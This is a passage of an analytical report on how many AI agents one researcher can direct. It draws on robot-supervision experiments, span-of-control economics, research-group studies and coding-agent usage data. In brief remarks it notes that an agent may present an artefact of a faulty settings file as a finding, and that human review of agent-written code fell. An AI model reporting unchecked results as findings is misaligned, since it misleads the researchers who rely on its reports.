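An agent's neglect time, the average time it works between exceptions, is 1/(k·a), and the interaction time is h. Their ratio is 1/(k·a·h), which is the capacity formula for AI agents. In the running case the ratio is 5/0.5 = 10, so on a perfectly regular schedule the researcher could keep ten agents working while she helped one more, for a team of 11. With the irregular timing in the queue model, the same team has 8.4 agents working on average instead of ten.

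Crandall and colleagues define neglect time by a performance threshold that the operator chooses, so it depends on her standards as well as on the machine. A lower threshold lets her neglect each robot for longer. A researcher who accepts rougher work from her agents can likewise direct more of them, so the number she can direct means little unless the standard of work is known.

### Races with simulated robots

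Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, tested the relationship with people who steered simulated robots through mazes to find targets. Olsen and Wood count only the machines at work, so their formula does not add one. They gave each person 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and recorded how many were moving on average. Groups of eight people raced for prizes because volunteers in earlier sessions had often made little effort.

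| Robot's response to an obstacle | Fan-out, dense maze | Fan-out, sparser maze | Fan-out, dense maze on a small screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Bounces off and keeps trying | 2.9 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Plans a way around | 5.1 | 9.1 | 4.0 |

The same person could use from one to nine robots, depending on the robots' intelligence, the difficulty of the maze and the quality of the display. Easier mazes helped the cleverest robots most, as the theory predicts, because they removed a larger share of the times those robots needed help.

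Olsen and Wood couldn't observe interaction time directly, since people spend most of it thinking. They inferred it by dividing the time a robot stayed active after a command by the measured fan-out. Interaction time should depend on the interface, not the robot, and in the first two races it did not differ significantly between the three types of robot. On the small screen, however, the simplest robots needed more interaction than the others. The formula was least reliable when people could barely keep one robot moving.

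In another race, the bouncing robots moved five times as fast and fan-out fell from 4.4 to 1.6, much as a faster agent reduces a researcher's span. The inferred interaction time also fell by about 28%, which Olsen and Wood attribute to less monitoring and less switching when fewer robots are active. This is indirect evidence that supervising a larger team makes each interaction longer. Because interactions were shorter, the extra speed brought some benefit. Multiplying speed by the number of moving robots suggests that the fast team covered about 80% more ground, whereas the capacity formula predicts no gain.

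An earlier attempt to measure neglect time may be more relevant to AI agents. Olsen and Wood placed robots at random, gave them random goals and timed how long they ran before they got stuck. This method consistently overestimated how long operators would leave the robots alone. Operators redirected the robots early when they saw dead ends coming, and they set short goals because they didn't trust the robots with longer ones. A laboratory that measures how long its agents can work unaided could, for the same reasons, overestimate how many agents each researcher can direct.

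### Predicting a team from one robot

Crandall and colleagues asked whether measurements on single robots could predict the performance of a team. They first had 40 students operate simulated robots while a second robot or arithmetic problems regularly distracted them. After 30 seconds of neglect, a robot following waypoints still worked at about 40% of its capacity, while robots that needed a joystick, or an instruction at every junction, had almost stopped making progress. Eight people then drove a real robot through a condemned building. The robot with waypoints again tolerated neglect better, but its advantage was smaller because it often miscalculated its position.

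For the main test, 13 people provided the single-robot measurements and 24 others each managed three robots. Predicted completion times were close to actual times in simple mazes. In complex mazes with robots that needed frequent instructions, people finished much sooner than predicted. Any robot could collect any target, so people spread the robots out, ignored those in quiet areas and directed the closest one when a target appeared.

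The fan-out formula assumes that every machine has its own work and needs regular service. That assumption may not hold for a researcher directing agents either. If two agents are testing related explanations for a collapsed run and one finds the cause, the researcher can leave the other's question unanswered.

### Problems that the operator does not notice

Cummings and Mitchell studied what happens when a vehicle needs attention and doesn't get it. Twelve people, most with some military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated aircraft on a mission to destroy air defences. Each person used one of four levels of automation, from a table of times to a system that armed and fired unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. In two half-hour sessions, unexpected events forced them to replan 7 or 13 times.

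Operators took 82 seconds on average to solve an aircraft's problem once they had turned to it. Waits while the operator helped other aircraft averaged 35 seconds. The longest waits averaged 264 seconds and occurred when the operator was idle because she hadn't noticed that an aircraft needed help. These waits made up 63% of all waiting time in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones.

Cummings and Mitchell add waiting time to the interaction time in the fan-out formula. An aircraft waits either in a queue, while the operator handles another one, or because she hasn't noticed its problem. In the harder sessions, adding these waits reduced the predicted number of aircraft per operator by 36% with the most automation and by up to 67% with less. These reductions are probably somewhat too large, because the operator loses no time while an aircraft is queued. But most of the waiting came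 from unnoticed problems, which do waste her time.

More help from the computer didn't always improve results. One version predicted when the operator would be overloaded and suggested changes to the schedule. The people using it became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and neglected the aircraft, and they had the worst results of the four groups. Each group had only three people, so this result suggests a risk but doesn't reliably measure it. The experiment also couldn't isolate the time operators took to switch between aircraft, because mouse movements show when an operator selects an aircraft but not when she has understood its situation.

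### One person and a swarm

Cummings and Mitchell cite earlier simulations in which one person could control between 1 and 12 aircraft, or up to 8 ground vehicles. Research on swarms considers larger groups. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) cites a field study that, judging by its title, examined whether one person can supervise 100 robots of different kinds. Nobody can attend to that many individually, since one minute each would take an hour and forty minutes.

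Swarm operators instead give instructions to the group. *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) describes a system in which the operator marks regions of interest on a tablet and the robots divide the exploration among themselves. Its developers tried it in a field test run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, but left measuring its effect on the operator's mental workload to later experiments.

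The person giving the instructions may also have a lot of help. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes five large field experiments in the same DARPA programme, in which the human team had five roles. A commander planned and revised the mission but did not command the swarm directly. The other roles were a swarm operator, an engineer responsible for the swarm's health, an officer in charge of logistics and safety, and staff who deployed and maintained the robots. Counting only the operator would greatly overstate the number of robots per person, although some of these jobs existed only because the robots had short-lived batteries and the tests needed safety staff.

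A researcher can also direct agents as a group, for example by telling 100 agents to repeat an ablation study on 100 different models. This saves her time setting goals but not handling exceptions. In the running example, 100 working agents would raise twenty exceptions an hour, and she could settle only two of them. Group commands increase her span only if the agents can solve more of their problems among themselves or if one answer settles many questions.

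### What carries over to research

The basic limit should carry over from robots to AI agents, because it depends on the ratio of time working alone to time needing help, not on the length of the task. A robot that needs one minute of help after every ten has the same fan-out as an agent that needs half an hour after every five hours. Irregular timing, supervisors who intervene early because they lack trust, and interfaces that make problems slow to understand should also matter for both. Task saturation, Olsen and Wood's term for not having enough separate work to occupy all the machines, should matter for both as well.

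An aircraft left waiting for its operator may fly into danger, while an agent can save its state and continue the next day, or work on other parts of its task in the meantime. This difference favours larger teams of agents, at least when the results aren't urgent.

Lapses of attention also take a different form with AI agents. An agent that raises an exception sends a message, and software can list these messages, so the researcher is unlikely to overlook one for long. A silent error, such as an unfair comparison in an ablation study, is closer to an unnoticed aircraft, but no display reveals it the way a map shows an operator that an aircraft is circling. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, make a similar point about supervisory control theory, which engineers developed for physical systems with a clear ground truth.

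Baum and colleagues conclude that supervisors of AI agents should put more of their effort into setting rules beforehand, including rules for when an agent must stop and ask, and into inspecting the work afterwards. Writing rules takes time, but in the running example, three extra minutes of instructions per task save time overall if they reduce the exception share from 40% to below 30%.

The experiments also lasted only minutes or hours, and most participants were students who had just learned the system. A researcher who works with her agents for months can learn which questions are urgent and which agents to trust, but she also has to remember experiments that may have run for days since she last looked at them. The figures from the supervision experiments, between 1 and 12 machines, are therefore weak evidence about how many agents she can direct.

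### When delay is costly

An organization can shorten its queues by changing its structure. *Delay Cost, Knowledge Hierarchy, and Wages* (Chen and Suen, 2015) adds the cost of delay to Garicano's model by assuming that a problem brings in less revenue the higher it has to go before someone solves it. When delay becomes more costly, the best organization has fewer layers and wider spans, and people at every level know more.

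Workers at the bottom do most of the extra learning, because a problem they solve themselves avoids the delay at every layer above. Extra knowledge in a middle layer avoids only the delays at the layers above it. Each manager can supervise more workers, because workers who know more ask fewer questions. Costly delay makes the firm smaller but raises its output per employee.

In the running case, giving the agents more knowledge greatly reduces delay. With ten agents, halving the exception share from 40% to 20% cuts the average wait before the researcher starts on a question from 52 minutes to 19. Half as many tasks raise a question, so the average wait across all tasks falls further, from 21 minutes to 4.

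Delay also weakens the case for letting a cheap model try every task before a stronger one. If each attempt takes two hours, a problem that neither can solve reaches the researcher two hours later than it would with the stronger model alone. If she is in a hurry, she may do better to start every task with the stronger model.

Chen and Suen tested their predictions on data from Colombian manufacturing plants from 1981 to 1991, using exports as a sign that delay was costly. After they allowed for size, productivity and other characteristics, plants had 0.02 fewer layers when they exported, on a scale from 0 to 3. Their managers had 0.14 more subordinates each, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Wages were higher at every level, which fits the prediction that everyone knows more.

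Plants that choose to export may differ in other ways, so Chen and Suen also predicted each plant's exporting from that of its neighbours in the same industry. The estimated effects then grew to 0.2 fewer layers and 5.1 more subordinates per manager. Managers had only 5.7 subordinates on average, so the second estimate seems too large to be due to delay alone. The neighbours' exports might also have affected plants' organization in other ways, for instance by changing the local supply of skilled workers, so the data are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

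### When an agent should ask

The agents can also shorten the queue by choosing their questions better. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (October 2026), Wang, Liu and Wang model several agents that share one person. Each agent's task lacks one piece of information, which may or may not be in existing records. For example, an agent running an ablation study might not know which learning rate the researcher wants for the comparison.

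In each period, an agent can search the records, do work that doesn't depend on the missing information, or wait. It can also send the person a question. She is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. While a question is pending, the agent can keep working or searching, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer. There is a penalty for each search, question and answer, and for every period in which a task remains unfinished.

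Each failed search lowers the chance that the next one will succeed. Suppose the answer has a 60% chance of being in the records, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success. If the earlier ones fail, the second has a 21% chance and the sixth only 2%. An agent with nothing else to do should therefore search until it has failed a certain number of times, then ask. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that has already asked should keep searching while the person is away, but stop once it has failed five times.

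An agent with other work should sometimes ask sooner, because it can do that work while the person answers, whereas a search would take time from that work. In another example, one extra unit of work raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. Allowing agents to withdraw questions can also raise this chance, because asking early is then less of a commitment. It still lowers the total cost, so an agent that asks more often is not necessarily worse.

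With several agents, the best order in which to answer them depends on the whole group. Suppose three agents can do nothing more until they get an answer, and the person is always available. One search would show whether an agent's answer is in the records. Agent A has the most urgent task and a 75% chance of finding its answer there. Agent B has a less urgent task and a 10% chance. Agent C has the least urgent task, and only the person can answer its question.

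| Agents that need an answer | Expected cost if she answers A first | Expected cost if she answers B first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 |

With only two agents, she should answer A, the urgent one, while B searches. B will probably need her next, but the short delay does little harm. When C is also waiting, answering A first would probably leave two agents in the queue. She should instead answer B while A searches, because A will probably find its own answer and leave her free for C. The correct order of A and B changes between the two cases although nothing about either agent has changed, so no ranking based only on each agent's own situation can always be right.

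Finding the best plan for a large group takes too much computation, so Wang and colleagues approximate it. They calculate the penalty for each task as if no other task needed the person, then add the extra penalty that each pair of tasks would incur by sharing her. Suppose two tasks both need her, she is available half the time, and the penalty for each period of delay is 4 for one task and 1 for the other. She should answer the task with the higher penalty first. The other task then waits two extra periods on average, so sharing her adds a penalty of 2.

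In tests on 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks, this method cost on average 0.07% more than the best possible plan. It cost 18% less than always asking about the most urgent task, 29% less than searching once before asking, and 31% less than asking in random order.

Most of these savings come from each agent choosing sensibly between searching and asking. The new method saved only 1.1% on average compared with a policy that made this choice well but ignored the other agents. Coordination helped more in larger groups, where the saving reached 12% with 48 tasks.

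Wang and colleagues also had language-model agents choose suppliers in groups of four tasks. The method saved 27% compared with always asking when the person was rarely available and searching used few resources. It saved nothing when the person was always available and searching used many, because asking at once was already the best plan. The "person" was a script that always gave the right answer, so the trial didn't test human attention. The agents also recognized every successful search, which real research agents may not do.

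The model leaves out guessing, the option most likely to cause silent errors. It also treats the person's availability as random and independent in each period. Researchers more often answer several questions in one sitting, and Wang and colleagues suggest that agents should then have their questions ready when the session starts.

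## Spans of control in firms and research groups

Data on firms and research groups show how many people experienced managers direct, but team sizes were not assigned at random. A manager with ten subordinates may differ from one with five in ability, budget or the kind of work the team does.

### What happens when firms add a layer

Garicano's model predicts that when a firm grows enough to add a layer of experts, everyone in the existing layers can know less. Caliendo, Monte and Rossi-Hansberg (2012), in *The Anatomy of French Production Hierarchies*, tested this on French manufacturing from 2002 to 2007. Their data cover 73,000 to 79,000 firms a year, which produced about 91% of the sector's value added. They sorted employees by occupation into four layers, from bottom to top: clerks and manual workers, supervisors, senior staff, and directors and salaried owners. They used hourly pay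 to measure knowledge.

Most firms have roughly the shape the model predicts. A layer earns more than the one below it in at least 87% of comparisons and works fewer total hours in at least 74%. But one exception is enough to break the pattern, so among firms with all four layers, only 54% have total hours that fall at every step from bottom to top.

Changes in pay are a stronger test of the knowledge model. In an average year, about 13% of firms added layers and 14% dropped them. Pay in the existing layers fell by 13.7% relative to trend in firms that added layers, and rose by 13.6% in firms that dropped them. Firms that grew without changing their layers paid more at every level. Firms that had just begun to export showed the same pattern. Most theories of pay predict that a growing firm raises wages whether or not it reorganizes, so the fall in pay at firms that added layers is good evidence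 for the model.

Pay fell most just below the new layer. In firms that went from three layers to four, it fell by about 1% for workers, 5% for supervisors and 18% for senior staff. This fits the theory, because the new director takes over the rare problems that senior staff used to handle. Relabelling could also explain some of the fall. If a firm promotes its best-paid senior manager to a new top layer, the average pay of the remaining senior staff falls even if their knowledge hasn't changed.

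The model predicted spans of control less accurately. If everyone in the existing layers knows less, they ask more questions, so each manager can support fewer people and the upper layers should grow proportionally more than the lower ones. In most cases, the lower layers grew proportionally more. Caliendo and colleagues suggest that experts may take longer to hire, that firms may have kept growing after they reorganized, or that the time it takes to communicate may have changed at the same time.

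### Better information and better communication

Garicano's model also predicts that subordinates decide more for themselves when knowledge is easier to acquire, and that managers make more of the decisions when help is easier to get. Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2010) tested this in about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries, in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*. Interviewers telephoned plant managers and asked how many direct reports they had and who made various decisions. The researchers then matched the answers to records of the software each firm used.

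| Technology | What it makes cheaper | Who decides more | Plant manager's span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise resource planning, a company-wide database | Information for plant managers | Plant managers | Not tested |
| Computer-aided design and manufacturing | Information for production workers | Workers | Wider |
| Data networks | Asking someone else | Headquarters | No clear effect |

Networks had no clear effect on spans, as the theory predicts, since managers answer each question faster but get more of them. Networks seemed to move decisions from workers to plant managers, but that result could easily be due to chance.

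The researchers estimate that a 60% increase in the use of design software goes with a span less than half a percent wider. To test for causes, they used each firm's distance from the birthplace of SAP, the leading seller of company-wide databases, and differences in telecommunications prices between countries. These tests supported the results for databases and networks but couldn't cover design software, so its link to spans is only a correlation.

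If agents behave like these workers, a laboratory that wants each researcher to direct more agents should improve the information agents can look up before it makes the researcher easier to reach.

### Who leads the larger teams

Law firms suit the theory well, because partners take the hard problems and associates take the routine ones. In a 2007 paper, Garicano and Hubbard used the 1992 Census of Services to study American law offices and found more associates per partner in larger markets. A partner in a big city can specialize in one field and still find enough hard cases to fill her time, so she needs associates to handle everything else.

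Research on law firms has found that more knowledgeable managers lead larger teams, according to a survey by Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg. *The Returns to Knowledge Hierarchies* (Garicano and Hubbard, 2016) estimates that working in hierarchies raises lawyers' output by at least 30%. This figure comes from fitting a knowledge-hierarchy model to lawyers' earnings, so it assumes the theory is right and doesn't test it.

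In *Performance, Career Dynamics, and Span of Control*, Smeets, Waldman and Warzynski used one company's records of who reports to whom and similarly found that managers who appeared more able had more subordinates.

Wide spans are risky to copy because their success depends partly on the researcher's skill. A laboratory's best researchers might each direct twenty agents and do well, but someone slower at diagnosing a failed training run would have a longer helping time, and the same twenty agents would spend much of the day waiting for her.

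### Why there is no universal number

Measured spans of control vary far too much to support the common advice that a manager should have about seven subordinates. In *The Flattening Firm*, Rajan and Wulf (2006) studied about 300 large American companies from 1986 to 1998. The number of people reporting directly to the chief executive rose from about four to about seven, while the number of layers between the chief executive and division heads fell.

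Spans on the factory floor can be much wider. Woodward (1965), in *Industrial Organization*, reported on about 100 manufacturing firms in south Essex, England. First-line supervisors averaged 23 subordinates in firms that made single items or small batches, 48 in mass production, and 15 in continuous processes such as chemical production.

The table shows, for each span, the most time a supervisor could give each subordinate in an eight-hour day if she did nothing else. It includes the managers of Colombian plants from Chen and Suen's study of delay.

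| Supervisor | Subordinates | Minutes a day for each |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, large US firms, 1986 | 4 | 120 |
| Managers in Colombian plants, 1981–1991 | 5.7 | 84 |
| Chief executives, large US firms, 1998 | 7 | 69 |
| Researcher in the running case | 10 | 48 |
| Supervisors, continuous processes | 15 | 32 |
| Supervisors, small batches | 23 | 21 |
| Supervisors, mass production | 48 | 10 |

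A span of seven is right for a manager whose subordinates each need a little over an hour of her day, but the time they need can differ by job. On an assembly line, problems are few and familiar, so ten minutes per worker may be plenty. The head of a division may need more than an hour, because he brings the chief executive problems that nobody else in the division could settle.

Continuous-process production may be the closest of Woodward's cases to a laboratory full of agents. The plant does most of the routine work, so the workers deal largely with faults, and their supervisors have less than a third as many subordinates as in mass production. Each of a researcher's assistants might likewise need more of her time once agents have taken over the easy experiments.

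Even for one job, the span of control can change quickly. The chief executives' span nearly doubled in twelve years. Their working day can't have doubled too, so they must have given each subordinate less time or spent less time on other things. Guadalupe and Wulf, using the same data, point to competition from foreign trade as a reason firms became flatter.

### Firms that adopted AI

Ewens and Giroud (2025), in *Corporate Hierarchy*, used employees' online résumés to measure the layers of more than 3,100 listed American companies from 2016 to 2023. Their algorithm ranks jobs by how people move between them. If analysts often become managers and managers seldom become analysts, the manager's job ranks higher. The algorithm puts jobs in the same layer if people tend to move sideways between them. The average firm has ten layers by this method, whereas studies that use occupation codes, like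 the French one, find four at most.

These layers are steps on a career ladder, which need not match the lines of supervision. A senior analyst can be a layer above a junior one without supervising anybody. The median firm in the sample has eight layers, and the median workforce is about 700 people. If each layer supervised the one below, a firm with eight layers and 700 people would have a span of only about 2.4. So when a firm loses a layer, its managers may have more subordinates, or it may just have merged two job titles.

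Ewens and Giroud measured AI adoption by job advertisements that ask for AI skills. They compared each firm with itself over time and controlled for its size and for trends common to all firms. On all four of their measures, firms had fewer layers when they hired more for AI, but each result was only weakly significant, at the 10% level. They describe the tests as under-powered because the number of layers in a firm changes little from year to year.

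*Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2025) also combines data from résumés and job advertisements. As firms invested in AI, the share of junior staff rose and the shares of middle managers and senior staff fell. The workforce also became more educated. The theory predicts both changes when knowledge becomes easier to acquire.

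It's hard to say whether AI caused any of this. Babina and colleagues found that firms that started with more highly educated and technical staff invested more in AI, and such firms may have been changing in other ways. Comparing a firm with itself over time controls for its permanent characteristics, but not for the effect of a new chief executive who hires AI specialists and cuts management in the same year. Firms were also becoming flatter well before they adopted AI. The French firms averaged 1.59 layers of management in 2002 and 1.50 in 2007.

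Ewens and Giroud have better evidence for a different cause of changes in firms' hierarchies. The Covid pandemic was an outside shock that suddenly increased demand for drug companies' products and gave them harder problems to solve. These companies then added about 4% more layers than other firms did, even after allowing for growth in their workforce. No comparable shock has caused some firms to adopt AI while preventing others from doing so.

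The technology was also different. For most of the period from 2016 to 2023, firms that advertised for AI skills wanted people to build prediction software, and they had no agents to direct. Prediction software could help junior staff answer their own questions, whereas generative AI can do some of their tasks. This may be why the share of juniors rose in Babina and colleagues' data, while junior hiring has fallen in the more recent studies that Garicano lists.

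More recent evidence is more limited. Fortune (2026) reports a survey of 15,000 professionals by Korn Ferry, a consulting firm, in which about 41% said their company had reduced its management layers in the previous year. The figure doesn't show how many of those companies did so because of AI, or whether the remaining managers could cope.

HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?* describes a study by Kim and Koning of companies built around AI. Companies that embed AI in their products employed about ten fewer people than otherwise similar firms. But firms whose job advertisements mentioned AI coding tools such as Cursor or GitHub Copilot were no smaller once the researchers allowed for other differences. A firm's size may therefore depend more on its kind of business than on whether its staff use AI tools.

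### Research groups

A research group is closer to the running case than a factory, because its leader mostly handles problems that nobody has solved before. In *Research groups: How big should they be?*, Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015) collected data on 398 principal investigators, who lead research groups, in the life sciences in Britain. Larger groups published more papers, but a group twice as large published less than twice as many. Citations and the standing of the journals they published in rose only very weakly with group size. They concluded that funders would get more from many small groups than from a few large ones, unless a postdoctoral researcher or PhD student costs less than a fifth as much as a group leader.

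Output per person could fall as a group grows even if the leader's attention doesn't run out, because the group still has only one leader. The threshold of a fifth suggests that a leader accounts for about as many papers as five other members. Suppose the leader accounts for five papers and each other member for one. A group with five other members then publishes ten papers, and one with ten publishes fifteen. Doubling the number of other members raises output by only half, although the tenth adds as much as the first. If the leader's attention were running out, each new member would add less than the one before.

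Selection can hide diminishing returns when research groups of different sizes are compared. Successful scientists win more grants and attract more students, so the leaders of large groups are probably better than average. Suppose an ordinary scientist publishes ten papers with five members, and a star publishes twenty with ten but would have published fourteen with five. The star's other five members added only six papers, but comparing the two groups would suggest that doubling a group doubles its output.

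Funding affects group sizes too. A group may stop at six members because the grant pays for six, even though its leader could have supervised ten. Another leader may take on fifteen because she has the money, and leave the newest students to learn from the older ones. So the typical size of a research group is a poor measure of how many people its leader can direct. Measuring what one more member adds would require something close to a lottery for research positions. Returns to the leader's attention presumably diminish at some point, because her hours are limited, but these data don't show where.

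The structure of a team may affect what it discovers as well as how much it publishes. *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation* (Xu, Wu and Evans, 2022) used 89,575 scientists' own reports of their contributions to papers to separate leading roles, such as directing the research, from supporting roles, such as collecting data. The study calculated the share of each team's members in leading roles, then estimated this share for more than 16 million other papers.

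Teams with few leaders and many supporters produced less novel work and more often developed existing ideas. Their papers were cited more in the short term but had less influence in the long term. Their leaders published more, and their supporters published less. The same person's work was also less novel in these teams than in flatter teams of the same size, so the difference is not only due to which scientists join which teams. It could still be due to the type of project, since a large survey or a routine trial needs many people to collect data and is unlikely to overturn a theory.

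Ewens and Giroud found that firms with more layers of hierarchy had more patents than similar firms with fewer layers, but other patents did not cite those firms' patents more often.

A researcher with ten agents is an extreme case of a team with one leader and many supporters. If the pattern seen in human teams carries over, she should expect many more ablation studies and extensions of known methods, and fewer surprising results. But human teams might show this pattern because junior members keep unorthodox ideas to themselves or have no time to pursue them. Agents might not have these problems, or they might have few unorthodox ideas to begin with.

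### What transfers to AI agents

A group leader spends part of her time on the research and part on her researchers' pay, morale, disagreements and careers. AI agents need only the time spent on the research. Suppose a leader spends three hours a week with each of seven junior researchers, including one hour on matters other than the research. Without that hour, the same 21 hours would be enough for ten.

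Some layers of human organizations also exist to give people jobs to be promoted into. Ewens and Giroud found that firms with more layers promote more people from within and keep their staff longer, which fits the theory that the prospect of promotion makes people work harder and stay. Agents don't need that incentive, so a laboratory can leave out any layer that doesn't solve problems or check work. An organization of agents could therefore be flatter than a human one that does the same research.

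A research leader can supervise more people once they are trained, which an average span doesn't show. A PhD student may need a lot of help in the first year and very little in the fourth, when she can also help newer students. The leader accepts the early teaching because of this later benefit. A new AI agent can do as much on its first day as it ever will, unless the group records what it learns or the developer improves the model. The leader avoids the first year of teaching, but doesn't gain an experienced member who needs little help and can help others.

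A researcher also learns over time whose results she can accept with little checking. She has to learn this separately for each person, but she learns it faster for agents because all copies of a model share a track record, and ten copies can complete as many tasks in a day as one would in two weeks. But that record can go out of date overnight if the developer replaces the model. Copies also share weaknesses, so ten copies of one agent may well misread a settings file in the same way, which seven colleagues are unlikely to do.

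A colleague who had run the ablation study with the faulty settings file would probably wonder why the two scores were identical and mention it, while an agent may report the match as a finding. People hide their mistakes too, especially if their careers depend on results, but leaders of human groups can still rely on a lot of this informal checking, which helps them supervise more people. A researcher who directs agents has to do this checking herself.

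Colleagues also know a lot that nobody has written down, such as which dataset the group stopped trusting last year or what a reviewer objected to in the previous paper. An agent lacks this background unless somebody supplies it. If explaining it takes the researcher an extra ten minutes per exception, her span in the running case falls from 10 to 7.5.

Differences in the pace of work make headcounts especially hard to compare. At full speed, the ten agents in the running case raise 16 exceptions in an eight-hour day. Eight junior researchers who each asked two questions a day would ask the same number, and so would two agents that worked five times as fast.

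## Software developers who run several coding agents

Coding tools log each request and each change to the code, so software development provides unusually good records of people directing several agents. A developer gives an agent a task, such as fixing a bug, and the agent edits the files and runs the program's tests. The result goes into a *pull request*, a proposed change that colleagues can review before someone merges it into the shared code. An agent's question to the developer counts as an exception, and time spent reviewing its pull request counts as checking time.

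Wang and colleagues give an example of two coding agents that stop at the same time to wait for answers from the same developer. One is building a daily sales report and needs the time zone that defines a business day. The other is building an online checkout and needs a decision on whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Each question may take only a minute to answer, but switching between the agents also takes time.

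### How many agents developers run at once

Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, measured the largest number of agents that each user of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had working at once during one week in June 2026. Outside OpenAI, 67.4% of users with business accounts and 63.9% of those with personal accounts never had two agents working at once, and most of the others never had more than two. Among OpenAI staff, only 10.7% never had two working at once, and 28.6% had five or more at some point.

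OpenAI's staff presumably have no more attention than other people, so something else must explain much of this gap. The company sets no limits on their use of AI, offers training and encourages them to share what works. The staff may also have more tasks that suit agents.

These peaks overstate how many agents people usually direct, because two agents count as simultaneous if their work overlaps for more than 30 seconds. Total running time is a better guide to a normal day. The median OpenAI employee who used Codex on June 11 had agents running for a total of 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile, the total was about 71 hours, equivalent to three agents working around the clock or nine working through an eight-hour day. The ten agents in our running example would work a similar amount, about 63 hours over an eight-hour day, excluding the time they spend waiting.

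Even so, an agent can run for hours while nobody directs it. The study also leaves out gaps of more than 30 minutes, which mostly occur when an agent is waiting for its user. It could therefore miss much of the time an agent spends on an ablation study, where the agent may wait hours for a training run to finish.

The Next Web points out that every figure comes from OpenAI, which sells Codex. In June 2026, the median OpenAI researcher produced over 50 times as many tokens (the small units of text that a model writes) as in November 2025. But Virtualization Review (2026) cautions that more tokens need not mean more completed work or better work.

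*Measuring AI Agent Concurrency*, by Jellyfish Research, covers a month of use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Jellyfish sells software that helps managers track engineering teams. At their peak, 84% of users ran one or two agents at once, 11.4% ran three and 4.7% ran four or more. Even this last group had only one agent active for over 80% of their time with the tool, two for 13.8% and four or more for 3.9%, so they averaged about 1.3 active agents.

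An average this low could mean that the agents need a lot of help and the extra ones spend their time waiting, as in the queue model. If that explains the 1.3, each hour of agent work takes about 45 minutes of the developer's time, compared with six minutes in the running case. But the average would be just as low if developers seldom had a second task ready to hand over, and the logs don't show which explanation is right. They also don't record any agents that a session starts by itself.

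### The supposed limit of four agents

Jellyfish is also the source of a widely repeated claim that people can manage no more than four agents. Tessl's *Why Developers Hit a Wall at 4 AI Agents* (2026) summarises a podcast with Nicholas Arcolano, Jellyfish's head of AI and research. According to the summary, even highly experienced engineers can usually manage at most four concurrent agents, and adding more only spreads their attention more thinly.

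Jellyfish Research's published analysis does not establish such a limit. It groups together everyone who peaked at four or more agents, so it can't show where the numbers stop rising. Jellyfish suggests that limited attention may explain its results but says it couldn't verify this. In a report on the first half of 2026, it lists infrastructure and cost alongside attention as obstacles to running more agents. The OpenAI staff who reached five or more are also evidence against a hard limit, although some may have done so only briefly.

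The analysis did find that people who ran more agents got more done. The median user who peaked at four or more agents saved 2.3 code changes per hour, while the median user who never ran more than one saved none. However, the median four-plus user had the tool active for 32.5 hours in the month, compared with only 0.7 hours for the median single-agent user, so this compares regular users with people who had barely tried agents. Somebody who uses agents for 32 hours also has far more chances to have several running at once, even without trying to.

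### How often developers step in

Johnston and colleagues describe users who step in to clarify, review or correct an agent's work, but they don't measure how often this happens. Some indirect evidence comes from the order of requests in a Codex session, where the first is more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve work that would take an experienced person over an hour. Developers seem to hand over a large task and then follow up with smaller corrections and additions.

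Jellyfish Research comes closer to a direct measure with an autonomy score based on stretches of agent activity without user action. The median score was 47.5% for people who peaked at four or more agents and zero for those who never ran more than one. This fits the theory, but it doesn't show that the first group had better agents, because they may have chosen easier tasks or accepted rougher work. A developer who types nothing for twenty minutes may also be reading everything the agent does, or may be away from the computer.

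Neither study follows individual users to see whether they step in less as they gain experience. Codex users handed over larger tasks over time, however. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of personal users who made at least one request worth an hour or more of human work rose from 35.4% to 70.2%. The share who requested at least eight hours of work rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. An AI model estimated these times from the requests, and the agents improved over the same months, so experience can account for only part of the change.

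Developers are also writing reusable instructions for their agents, called *skills* in Codex. A skill might describe how a team formats its charts or prepares a recurring report. The share of weekly users who used at least one skill, including those that come with Codex, rose from 5.4% in early March 2026 to 26.6% in June. Among OpenAI's staff it was 96.2%. Skills serve much the same purpose as the shared record of answers discussed earlier, and they may help OpenAI's staff run more agents. But the staff's unlimited access and greater interest in the technology could explain why they both use skills and run more agents.

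### A firm that doubled its output

Better evidence on experience comes from a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Average monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline.

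To estimate how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using it. They allowed for other changes at the company by comparing these developers with others whose AI use didn't change in the same months. Output rose by about 12% when developers started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. After nine months it was about twice as high as before. The estimated gain by April 2026 was 46% in a stricter calculation that allows for everything that affected the whole company in a given month.

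The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the developers weren't just splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. But productive developers may use AI more because they have more work, and better models arrived while everyone was gaining experience. The study by He and colleagues could not separate these effects. It also doesn't record how many agents each developer ran, so we can't infer anyone's span of control from a doubling of output.

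The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times.

| | Earlier | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

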